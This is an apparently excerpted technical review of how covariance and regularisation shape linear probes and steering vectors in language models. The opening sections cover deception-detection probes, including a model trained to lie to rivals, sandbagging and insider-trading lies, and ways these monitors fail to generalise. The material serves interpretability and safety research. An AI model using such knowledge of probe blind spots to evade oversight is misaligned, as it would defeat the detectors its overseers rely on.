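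Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, after which it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 on rival ones, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, which means they still contained the information about truth.

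The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels. That probe may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version, an instructed model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against copying. But no model that Jayabahu tested lied reliably in that version.

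Aliasing alone doesn't determine what a probe measures. Two other trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on their ally conversations scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Ordinary validation doesn't determine what a probe measures either. For one system prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on conversations with that prompt and a probe trained on conversations with a different prompt were both perfect on new ally conversations, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986, respectively, on the same rival conversations.

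A similar ambiguity affects *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. For four of its five truth types, the user asks for a fact, so the true statement is also the requested one. In the expectation-inverted data, the true statement is not the requested one. A probe that tracked only literal truth would score near 0 on this data, and one that tracked only compliance with the request would score near 1. The probes scored 0.55, so they may track a mixture of the two. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the truth types. Reversing its labels gives 0.72, so it had partly learned literal truth with the sign flipped.

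### Training data or global geometry?

Changing the training examples while holding the model and layer fixed helps separate the two explanations. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, did this with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some prompts instructed the model to deceive, while others only gave it a reason to, so that any deception was spontaneous. Probes trained on spontaneous deception reached 98% balanced accuracy on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 89% on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous deception itself.

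The gap was much larger when probes had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. Probes trained on instructed deception identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. The labels for instructed deception came from the instruction, so these probes may have learned to recognise the instruction instead of the deception. The mean differences for instructed and spontaneous deception were still partly aligned, with cosines of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, far above the 0.01 expected by chance.

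Wording can mislead a detector in the same way. *The Geometry of Lies* built one direction by contrasting honest characters with role-played characters who deny knowledge they have. On the hazardous questions, it flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials. Among replies with identical wording, its AUROC was 0.71, within the range of random directions. Another direction, built by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, reached 0.79 on the same replies, just above that range. This second direction did not work on every model. It may also detect something besides knowledge, because the lies and honest denials answered different questions.

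Low variance doesn't seem to make the signal hard to find either. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) compared probes trained on other data with probes trained on each test's own data, restricted to 100 principal directions.

| Test | Trained on other data, all directions | Trained on the test's own data, 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirming a lie | 0.874 | 0.936 |
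| Insider trading, first report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The information was available in a small part of the space, but the first set of probes learned directions that didn't generalize. Global geometry can still contribute to such failures, because many directions can fit a small training set and the covariance affects which one a method selects. But whitening can't resolve whether a label means "true" or "as requested" if every training example fits both descriptions.

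## How covariance changes the direction a probe finds

When many directions separate honest from dishonest answers, the covariance of the hidden states largely determines which one a method finds. The mean difference doesn't take covariance into account, but most probes do, and their directions differ from it because they give less weight to directions in which hidden states vary for unrelated reasons. This improves detection, but a probe's weights no longer show where the model encodes the concept, and without a regularization penalty they can be mostly noise.

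### How each method weighs variance

The Fisher discriminant combines the mean difference Δ with the covariance Σ within each group:

w = Σ⁻¹Δ

Along each principal direction of Σ, the weight is the gap between the group averages divided by the variance. A direction with a wide gap therefore gets a small weight if hidden states in the same group also vary a lot along it. The score with these weights has the largest gap between the groups, relative to the spread within them, of any linear score.

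Ridge regression predicts a number f, such as a year or a label of 0 or 1, and penalises large weights:

loss = (sum over examples j of (w·hⱼ + b − fⱼ)²) + λ‖w‖²

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, which gives the same direction as the discriminant if f is a two-valued label. A larger λ turns the direction towards the mean difference.

Logistic regression has no closed-form solution, but with unlimited data from two normally distributed groups that share a covariance, it also finds the discriminant's direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) points out that with fewer examples than coordinates and almost no penalty on its weights, it tends towards the direction that leaves the widest margin between the groups. A very strong penalty moves its direction to the mean difference.

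Sadeghi and Becker connect the two extremes with a family of directions, where I is the identity matrix:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

Adding λ to every variance hardly affects the large ones but keeps the small ones from producing huge weights.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1 within each group, and the group means differ by (2, 1). If a probe uses this difference as its weights, the groups' average scores differ by 5, but the standard deviation within each group is about 20. If the groups are normally distributed, the probe's AUROC is 0.57. The linear discriminant divides each coordinate's mean difference by its variance, which gives weights of (0.02, 1). The average scores then differ by 1.04, with a standard deviation of 1.02 within each group, and the AUROC rises to 0.76.

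| λ | Direction of the weights | Angle from mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | (0.02, 1) | 62° | 0.76 |
| 1 | (0.04, 1) | 61° | 0.76 |
| 10 | (0.2, 1) | 52° | 0.67 |
| 100 | (1.01, 1) | 18° | 0.58 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | (2, 1) | 0° | 0.57 |

The skew of the spectrum limits how far apart the two extremes can be. If κ is the largest variance within a group divided by the smallest, the lowest possible cosine between the discriminant and the mean difference is:

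2√κ / (1 + κ)

The two directions coincide when all variances are equal. They can be up to 79° apart when κ is 100, and 89° when κ is 10,000.

Real hidden states show a similar loss of accuracy. Sadeghi and Becker tested this family of probes on truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probes had a λ close to the average variance per coordinate and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference.

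λ can't be zero when there are fewer examples than coordinates, because the estimated Σ then has no inverse. As λ approaches zero, the formula keeps only the part of Δ that lies in directions where training examples from the same group don't vary at all. That part separates the training groups perfectly, but possibly only by chance.

### Weights and activation patterns

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The weights (1, −1) subtract the heartbeat and recover the brain signal exactly, so the second sensor gets a large weight even though it records none of that signal.

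In another of their examples, two groups differ only in the first channel, yet the best weights are (1, 2). The second channel gets twice the weight because its noise is correlated with the noise in the first and helps cancel it. Using both channels raises the score's correlation with the label from 0.83, for the first channel alone, to 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a probe's weights from its activation pattern:

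a = Cw

C is the overall covariance of the data. Each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score, so it measures how strongly that coordinate changes with the score. In the example with weights (1, 2), the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly identifies the first channel.

For the Fisher discriminant, the pattern is always parallel to the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying the weights (0.02, 1) by the variances 100 and 1 gives the mean difference, (2, 1). Using C instead of the within-group covariance adds only a multiple of Δ, so the direction stays the same.

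Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured how far probe weights diverge from patterns in language models. They copied individual hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning into runs where the model had to answer immediately, and used probes to predict whether the copied state would lead to the correct answer. Across 150 logistic probes (25 tasks, three layers and two models), the median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was much lower, at 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

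The 0.99 is mostly a consequence of how logistic regression works. With a weak penalty, training ends when the predicted probabilities and the labels have almost the same covariance with each coordinate. The labels' covariance with the coordinates is proportional to the mean difference. The lower cosines are more informative because they show how far the probes' directions are from the mean difference.

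The weights were also less stable than the patterns and mean differences. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained five versions of each probe on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity between those two was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen for the weights, and 0.99 in both models for the patterns and mean differences.

### Accurate probes with nearly unrelated directions

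Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found even larger angles in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave models conflicting instructions in the system prompt and the user message, such as to answer in JSON and to answer in plain prose. They then trained probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict which instruction the model would follow. The table gives each method's best layer in Llama-3.1-8B.

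| Method | Balanced accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.81 | 14 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.97 | 26 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 20 |

Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine between the mean difference and the discriminant was 0.022, hardly more than between two random directions. By the formula above, a cosine this small requires the largest variance within a group to be at least about 8,000 times the smallest. The average was 0.069 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.296 between logistic regression and the discriminant.

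However, these methods differ in accuracy. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the two instructions and which side asked for what reached 0.80, and the mean difference hardly improved on that. The three directions are perpendicular to three different boundaries, which put many of the same prompts on the correct side. They can't all be perpendicular to the same boundary, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe them, because a flat boundary has only one perpendicular direction.

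The discriminant in this study used a λ of only 0.000001, so directions with very little variance could get very large weights. High accuracy on new prompts shows that the discriminant's score is informative, but the model may not use the directions with the largest weights.

### Low-variance noise in unregularised probes

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested whether models use the directions that regression probes find. Their theory starts from the principal directions of the hidden states. Coordinates along these directions are uncorrelated, so the ridge loss splits into a separate problem for each direction. If zⱼ is the position of example j along one direction and fⱼ is the target, both with their means subtracted, the weight w for that direction minimises:

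(sum over j of (w zⱼ − fⱼ)²) + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of examples n gives:

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance between the direction and the target, and σ² is the variance along the direction.

Now consider a direction that has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample, its covariance with the target is still not exactly zero. It is typically about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Without a penalty, the weight is therefore about:

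σ_f / (σ√n)

The weight a probe gives an irrelevant direction grows without limit as the direction's standard deviation σ shrinks. For example, with 8,000 examples and σ_f = 1, an irrelevant direction with a standard deviation of 100 gets a weight of about 0.0001, while one with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets about 1.1. With a ridge penalty of λ = 10,000, both get about 0.0001.

Without regularisation, each irrelevant direction changes the probe's score by about the same small amount, σ_f/√n, which is the direction's weight multiplied by σ. The probe can therefore still predict the target even when its weight vector points almost entirely along irrelevant directions with low variance.

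Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. Each prompt has the form "[name] was born in 19", so the model's next digit gives the decade. The probes predict the year of birth from the layer 8 hidden state at the end of the name.

To test a direction, the researchers took the hidden states for two people and replaced the first state's component along that direction with the second's. If the model uses the direction for birth years, its predicted decade should move towards the second person's. The researchers also used distributed alignment search to train a direction to make these swaps work.

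| Direction | Prediction error for birth year | Error after swap | Variance along direction | Angle from causally trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Causally trained | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unregularised probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the ridge probe's direction roughly halved that error. This direction was close to the causally trained one, although the ridge probe was trained only to predict birth years. On new people, the unregularised probe's prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's stayed at 0.27 to 0.28, so a test on held-out data would have revealed the problem.

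A swap moves the hidden state only as far as two people naturally differ. These differences are small along the unregularised direction, with a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with 2 along the ridge direction. The experiment therefore shows that natural variation along the unregularised direction hardly affects the model, but it doesn't test whether a much larger change would. Emneby and colleagues also searched the span of the 100 principal directions with the largest unregularised weights and found no combination that would change the predicted decade.

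The top principal direction has a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times that of the useful direction found by ridge, but the ridge probe gives it little weight. As λ grows, the probe's weights become proportional to each direction's covariance with the target, so a direction with a huge variance but no relation to birth year still gets a weight near zero.

A held-out test doesn't always reveal that steering with a probe will have little effect. Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states, where they could list every possible input up to eight tokens. The unregularised probe put 91.5% of its squared weight on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, so small that it may be only rounding error. On held-out sequences, this probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe, but steering with it had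 almost no effect. Sampling noise can't explain the covariance because the data include every sequence, and the researchers leave its source open.

The evidence covers only regression on numerical targets, for birth years in one language model and for a toy process. Most probes for honesty and harm use logistic regression on labels, which Emneby and colleagues leave for future work. They chose λ by its effect in the swap experiment, on the same data they used to fit the probes. The ridge direction became less effective when λ was too large, so adding a penalty doesn't guarantee that the probe finds a direction the model uses.

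### Why LEACE uses whitening

Researchers sometimes erase a concept from hidden states to test whether a model depends on it. Covariance determines how much other information the erasure destroys. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same mean. Equal means are sufficient because, for the usual loss functions, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every hidden state were equal to its group's mean. If those means are identical, the classifier would make the same prediction for every group, which is no better than a constant guess.

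An eraser therefore has to remove the mean difference. It can do this by subtracting a multiple of Δ from each hidden state, but it needs a rule for choosing the multiple. The rule that changes the hidden states least, measured by average squared distance, gives the LEACE formula for a concept with two values:

new h = h − Δ · (ΔᵀC⁻¹(h − μ)) / (ΔᵀC⁻¹Δ)

The fraction is a score from the Fisher discriminant, because C⁻¹Δ and Σ⁻¹Δ are parallel. LEACE thus uses the best linear probe to estimate how much of the concept a hidden state contains, then subtracts that amount along the mean difference. This is equivalent to whitening the hidden states, removing one direction by orthogonal projection, and undoing the whitening.

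In the two-dimensional example with groups of equal size, the total variance is about 102. Removing the mean-difference direction by orthogonal projection, without whitening, changes the hidden states by an average squared distance of 81, because that direction also carries most of the unrelated variance. LEACE changes them by only 6. Both methods make the group means equal, but removing the component along the probe's weights would leave a gap between the means.

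Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with a method that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. They used each method to erase information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. Prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with the other method. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69. Without the adjustment for correlations, the experiment would have greatly overstated how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

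The guarantee holds only for linear classifiers and for the data used to compute the formula. He, Li and colleagues (2026) identify another limit in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* and demonstrate it on image data. If two labels are associated, as harm and refusal usually are, an eraser that makes the first unreadable both overall and within each value of the second also destroys the linear signal for the second. After LEACE removes harm, for example, a probe might still detect it among the prompts that a model refuses.

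### Centring, rescaling and dropping coordinates

Subtracting the common mean doesn't change a ridge or logistic probe that has an unpenalised constant, but it can make training easier. Wagh and Singh failed to detect ungrammatical sentences with a small neural network trained for ten passes over the data. They describe its input as effectively constant, because values for different sentences differed only in the third or fourth decimal place. But the values were only around 0.003, and a cosine of 0.9999 between two vectors still allows them to differ by about 1.4% of their length. The network began by normalising each vector, which doesn't remove an offset that all the vectors share, and it may not have learned weights large enough to pick up the remaining differences.

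Multiplying every hidden state by the same number changes the effective strength of the penalty. The average variance per coordinate is about 0.01 in Sadeghi and Becker's LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model. In their family of directions, λ = 1 is therefore a strong penalty in LLaMA and almost none in Gemma. Comparing models at the same λ could produce different honesty directions just because their hidden states differ in scale.

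Standardising each coordinate has a larger effect, because it changes which weights the penalty discourages. With a very strong penalty, the weights in the original coordinates become proportional to Δₖ/σₖ² instead of Δₖ. In the two-dimensional example, this raises the AUROC of a heavily penalised probe from 0.57 to about 0.76. Mehrafarin and Konstas standardised their data to stop a few high-variance coordinates from dominating the probe. But standardising also enlarges any coordinates that contain only faint noise.

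Full whitening removes the protection that ridge regression provides against low-variance noise. Once every direction has the same variance, the penalty shrinks them all equally. The probe then finds the discriminant direction, with its inflated weights, however strong the penalty is. This may be one reason whitening lowered classification accuracy in modern text-embedding models.

Dropping a rogue coordinate can help or hurt a probe. In the two-dimensional example, the second coordinate alone has an AUROC of 0.76, so dropping the first fixes the mean difference with almost no loss in performance. But if a rogue coordinate shares noise with others, like the sensor that records only the heartbeat, a probe can use it to cancel that noise, and dropping it would lower accuracy. Dropping rogue coordinates also doesn't correct inflated weights at the other end of the spectrum.

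### Probes for harm and honesty

A small cosine between two honesty probes is weak evidence that a model has two kinds of honesty, because two methods can produce nearly perpendicular weights from the same examples. Comparing the probes' scores on the same texts, as the covariance-weighted cosine does, avoids this problem. Close agreement can also mislead, because a heavily penalised logistic probe points in nearly the same direction as the mean difference in any model. The agreement Herbster and colleagues found between their honesty probe and the mean difference may therefore partly reflect the penalty.

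Probe weights are also poor evidence about whether values lie in high- or low-variance directions, because dividing by the variance pushes the weights towards low-variance directions whatever the data or concept. The mean difference or the activation pattern is a better guide to where the hidden states differ.

How much covariance matters depends on the concept and the data. In the small models Llorente-Saguer studied, the mean difference already ranked harmful prompts almost as well as an optimised direction, so correcting for covariance could hardly have improved the ranking. The correction made a large difference for truthfulness and sentiment in the models Sadeghi and Becker studied.

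Datasets for value concepts are often much smaller than the one for birth years, so the penalty and the choice of method strongly influence the result. Researchers who only need a detector can choose the penalty that gives the highest accuracy on new kinds of lies or harmful requests. Claiming that the model uses the direction also requires an intervention, and the penalty that works best for detection may not work best for steering.

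## How covariance changes which direction steers best

The best directions for steering are closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing are. Correcting for covariance helps a probe ignore unrelated variation, but a step along the corrected direction moves the hidden state only partly towards the concept. The mean difference is also flawed, because it includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of examples, such as topic or style.

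### The common offset in a steering vector

Suppose a researcher has examples of a target behaviour but no contrasting examples. The simplest steering vector is the average of their hidden states. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each hidden state as a sum of three parts:

h = αf + b + v

Here f is the direction of the behaviour, α is its strength, b is the offset that all hidden states share, and v is whatever is specific to one example. Averaging the hidden states over many examples roughly cancels out the v terms, leaving αf + b. The average hidden state over a broad sample of ordinary text is a good estimate of b, and subtracting it leaves αf. This is mean-centring, which the researchers adapted from Mu and Viswanath's correction for word vectors.

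For example, if the offset is (10, 0) and the behaviour adds (0, 1), the average is (10, 1). A step of length 1 along this average moves the second coordinate by about 0.1. After centring removes the offset, a step of the same length moves it by 1.

Jorgensen and colleagues found this problem in real models. In GPT-2 XL, they listed the words each steering vector favoured most. Without centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all had the same top five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, the fantasy vector favoured words like "enchanted", and the science fiction vector favoured words like "interstellar".

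Centring also improved steering. When GPT-2 Small continued toxic comments, a centred vector from affectionate text reduced toxicity more than the uncentred version. In GPT-J-6B, the researchers averaged hidden states over examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the average while the model processed prompts without examples. At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy on six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly because of large gains on capitals and English-to-French translation.

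Centring didn't help at every layer, and differences in anisotropy between layers didn't predict where it would, so a large offset isn't enough to predict the benefit. Subtracting a background average also has a drawback, because the resulting vector contains every difference between the target examples and ordinary text. For instance, the affectionate text came from GPT-3.5, so its vector may partly encode that model's style.

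Most steering vectors for honesty and harm come from two contrasting sets, so the offset already cancels out and they don't need mean-centring.

### Comparing directions at the same side effect

It's hard to compare steering directions fairly, because a stronger push changes the target behaviour more but also changes everything else more, a problem that also limited Acharya and colleagues' steering test. Sadeghi and Becker solved this by comparing directions at a fixed side effect, measured on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

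side effect = average of KL(p before steering ‖ p after steering)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and p is the model's next-token distribution. For each model and concept, they limited the side effect to the amount produced by a mild push along the mean difference.

They compared 14 directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B: the mean difference Δ, and (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ at 13 values of λ. As λ grows, the second kind of direction approaches the mean difference. They expressed λ as a multiple of τ, the average variance per coordinate within the groups.

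For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. They measured the steering effect as the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the shift from negative to positive words.

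In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best with λ between 0.3τ and 3τ, while steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ. A test at ten depths in each model gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 cases. In the one exception, an early layer of Llama, the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. The ordering also held in the four cases where rotating hidden states towards a direction could reach the same level of side effects as adding it.

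### Why good probes steer poorly

In the example of the two brain sensors, weights of (1, −1) cancel the heartbeat. But adding (1, −1) to a recording raises the first sensor and lowers the second, while a real change in the brain signal affects only the first. Half of the squared length of (1, −1) therefore goes into the second sensor, which doesn't record the brain signal.

Sadeghi and Becker made this idea into a prediction. If the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference, then at equal side effects:

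effect of w / effect of Δ ≈ (permitted push along w / permitted push along Δ) × cos(w, Δ)

The most covariance-corrected directions had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. They disturbed neutral text slightly less, so they could be pushed 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, but this did not make up for the low cosine. Across the 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. The formula predicted the size of the effects less accurately, particularly in Gemma, where it predicted 0.33 for truthfulness at λ = τ and the measured value was 0.64.

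### What changed with matched texts

In the main experiment, the texts used to find a direction differed from those used for steering. The sentiment probes, for example, used the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with matching texts. They chose the best λ on one half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half. The table gives steering effects relative to that of the mean difference, which is set to 1.

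| Concept and model | λ = τ, different texts | Best λ, different texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best λ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 1.01 | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 1.31 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

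With different texts, a partly corrected direction steered sentiment 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. With matched texts, this gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The 87% gain for truthfulness in Gemma is measured against a weakened baseline. Matching the texts meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt, which cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19 and also lowered the best direction's effect, to 0.39.

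In all six matched comparisons, the best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. It is much less certain whether some covariance correction steers better than the mean difference, because the result varied with the concept, the layer and the texts.

Gemma's results also show that a direction that detects a concept poorly can still steer the model. Its mean differences barely separated the groups, with AUROCs of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet they steered about as strongly as those in the other two models. Most of their length seems to lie along directions unrelated to the concept. That unrelated part could be chance error, which is largest in high-variance directions, or a real but irrelevant difference between the two sets of texts.

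### Steering towards "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker also tested declining to answer, a behaviour closer to honesty. They gave the models 4,000 factual questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. The steering vector was the mean difference between questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts and questions that it answered correctly at least once.

Among questions with no correct attempt, they called a wrong answer uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if the model repeated it in at least four. Steering turned an additional 44% of uncertain errors into "I don't know" in Llama, 30% in Qwen and 18% in Gemma, compared with 5%, 4% and 2% of confident errors. A random direction with the same side effect changed 7%, 9% and 1% of the uncertain errors.

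In Qwen and Gemma, the probe direction steered this behaviour about as well as the mean difference did, but in Llama it steered less well. The gap between probing and steering therefore depends on the concept.

### Carrying directions from one model to another

Models have different coordinates, so a direction from one can't be used directly in another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts. If M converts model A's hidden states into model B's, a steering vector v from A becomes Mv in B. Converting a probe from A to B requires the reverse map. If N converts B's hidden states into A's, the probe's weights w become Nᵀw.

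Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC that the second model's own probe achieved. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 comparisons they kept a smaller share than the probes did. The transfer rule also mattered, since probes carried into Gemma with the steering rule did at best slightly better than chance. This supports Yao and colleagues' point that a probe and a displacement are different kinds of object.

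The evidence that probes transfer better is only suggestive. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so it understates losses in very accurate probes. When transfer was measured by the gap between the groups in standard deviations, probes did better in only 9 of 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss in steering. By criteria fixed in advance, 9 of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive.

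### Removing variation shared with other concepts

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use the covariance of other concepts to filter out topics or styles that happen to go with the target concept in the examples. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, needs examples of several classes, one of which is the target:

1. Average the means of all the classes to get a grand mean, μ_G. The target's displacement is δ = μ(target) − μ_G.
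2. For each class c, compute the scatter matrix S(c), the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over that class's examples. This equals the covariance within the class plus the contribution from its own displacement.
3. Subtract the average scatter of the other classes, with a weight r: A = S(target) − r · average S(others).
4. Find the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. These are the k perpendicular directions in which the target's scatter most exceeds the weighted scatter of the others.
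5. Keep only the part of δ that lies along these k directions, and use it as the steering vector.

Step 4 has an exact solution, so the method requires no training. It differs from whitening because it keeps or drops directions without enlarging any of them. Suppose most of the target examples are about one topic, while the other classes cover many topics. In this invented example, the other classes' means lie very close to the grand mean, and r = 1:

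| Direction | Displacement of target | Variance in target | Variance in other classes | Score in A | Displacement divided by variance in other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 3 | 20 | 100 | −71 | 0.03 |
| Concept | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Faint noise | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |

The plain displacement, (3, 2, 0.1), points mostly along the topic. The Fisher discriminant divides each component by its variance, which gives (0.03, 2, 10), a direction almost entirely along the noise. Contrastive Covariance Steering with k = 2 gives (0, 2, 0.1), which points almost entirely along the concept.

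Whitening the hidden states before taking a mean difference would not change the steering step here, because converting the result back to the original coordinates gives exactly the original mean difference.

The method still depends on the examples and on r. If the topic variance were 100 in every class, the topic's score would be 9 and the method would keep it unless r were higher. It would also keep a feature that is common in the target examples but absent from all other classes. For example, if every honest example followed the same written instruction and no example in any other class did, the method couldn't separate honesty from obedience to that instruction.

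### Testing the filter

Xenos and colleagues tested the filter by introducing a topic bias. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark that rates answers from 0 to 2 for concept, fluency and relevance to the request, and drew about 90% of the examples from one of five topics. The cosine between the steering vector and the topic direction was 0.85 without the filter and 0.07 with it. The bias cut the unfiltered vector's score by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The filtered vector's score fell by 12% to 0.543, close to the 0.583 the researchers got by removing the known topic direction.

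They also compared the method with six other steering methods in three models. The table gives average scores out of 100 for expressing one of the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness, while staying fluent and on task. The fixed version uses k = 32 and r = 1 for every trait, and the tuned version uses values chosen separately for each trait.

| Model | No steering | Mean difference | Best rival method | Filter, fixed settings | Filter, tuned |
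|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9 | 75.2 | 82.9 | 80.1 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 84.2 | 86.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.7 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 82.4 |

Tuning accounts for much of the advantage on personality traits. With fixed settings, the filter did slightly worse than the mean difference in Gemma and clearly better in the other two models. The researchers tested the parts of the method separately on AxBench, and filtering improved both the ordinary mean difference and the displacement from the grand mean in all three models.

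The gains on TruthfulQA were larger and depended less on tuning. The score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. In Llama, the score rose from 51.8 without steering to 79.9 with fixed settings and 80.3 with tuning. In Gemma, it rose from 79.5 to 92.2 with tuning, compared with 84.8 for the mean difference.

It's unclear why the filter works on TruthfulQA, which supplies only truthful and untruthful answers. If those are the only two classes, their means lie equally far from the grand mean. With r = 1, these displacements cancel out of A, so the gap between the two means doesn't affect which directions the filter keeps. It keeps those along which truthful answers vary more than untruthful ones. The improvement may come mainly from discarding directions that disrupt the model's answers.

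### When covariance makes no difference

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, argue that the mean difference is already the best direction if the examples come from the model's own fine-tuning data. Their proof makes two assumptions about the hidden states on that data:

- The density of hidden states is elliptical. It depends only on the distance from the mean, measured relative to the covariance.
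- A flat boundary perpendicular to one of the principal directions, u, separates the two groups, such as requests the model refuses and requests it answers.

Consider an elliptical cloud split into two groups by a boundary perpendicular to one of its principal directions, u. The cloud is symmetric along each principal direction, so the two groups have the same average along every principal direction except u. The difference between their means therefore points along u, which is also the shortest way across the boundary. Both results hold whether the variance along u is high or low.

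These assumptions also imply that every direction in Sadeghi and Becker's family is identical. The same symmetry makes u a principal direction of the covariance within the groups, so multiplying the mean difference by (Σ + λI)⁻¹ changes its length but not its direction. In practice, the directions at the probe end were far from the mean difference. Some of that gap is sampling error, but the large differences in how well the family's directions detect truthfulness and sentiment in new texts suggest that the assumptions fail for both concepts in those models.

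The refusal experiments don't establish that training a model on a dataset makes that dataset's vector steer better, either. Bodin and colleagues computed vectors from seven safety datasets, three of which were part of the training data for Tülu-3-8B. They scored each vector by the share of prompts for which at least one steering strength produced the intended change between refusing and answering. In Tülu, the three training datasets averaged 0.96 and the other four averaged 0.89. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no known training on any of the seven, the averages were 0.91 and 0.82. The three datasets had a larger advantage in Llama, so they may contain better examples.

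### What predicts whether steering will work

Braun looked for properties of the hidden states that predict which behaviours a mean difference can steer. The study used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as preferring a small immediate reward to a larger later one. For each behaviour, Braun computed a steering vector from 250 pairs of matching and non-matching answers and tested it on 500 other questions.

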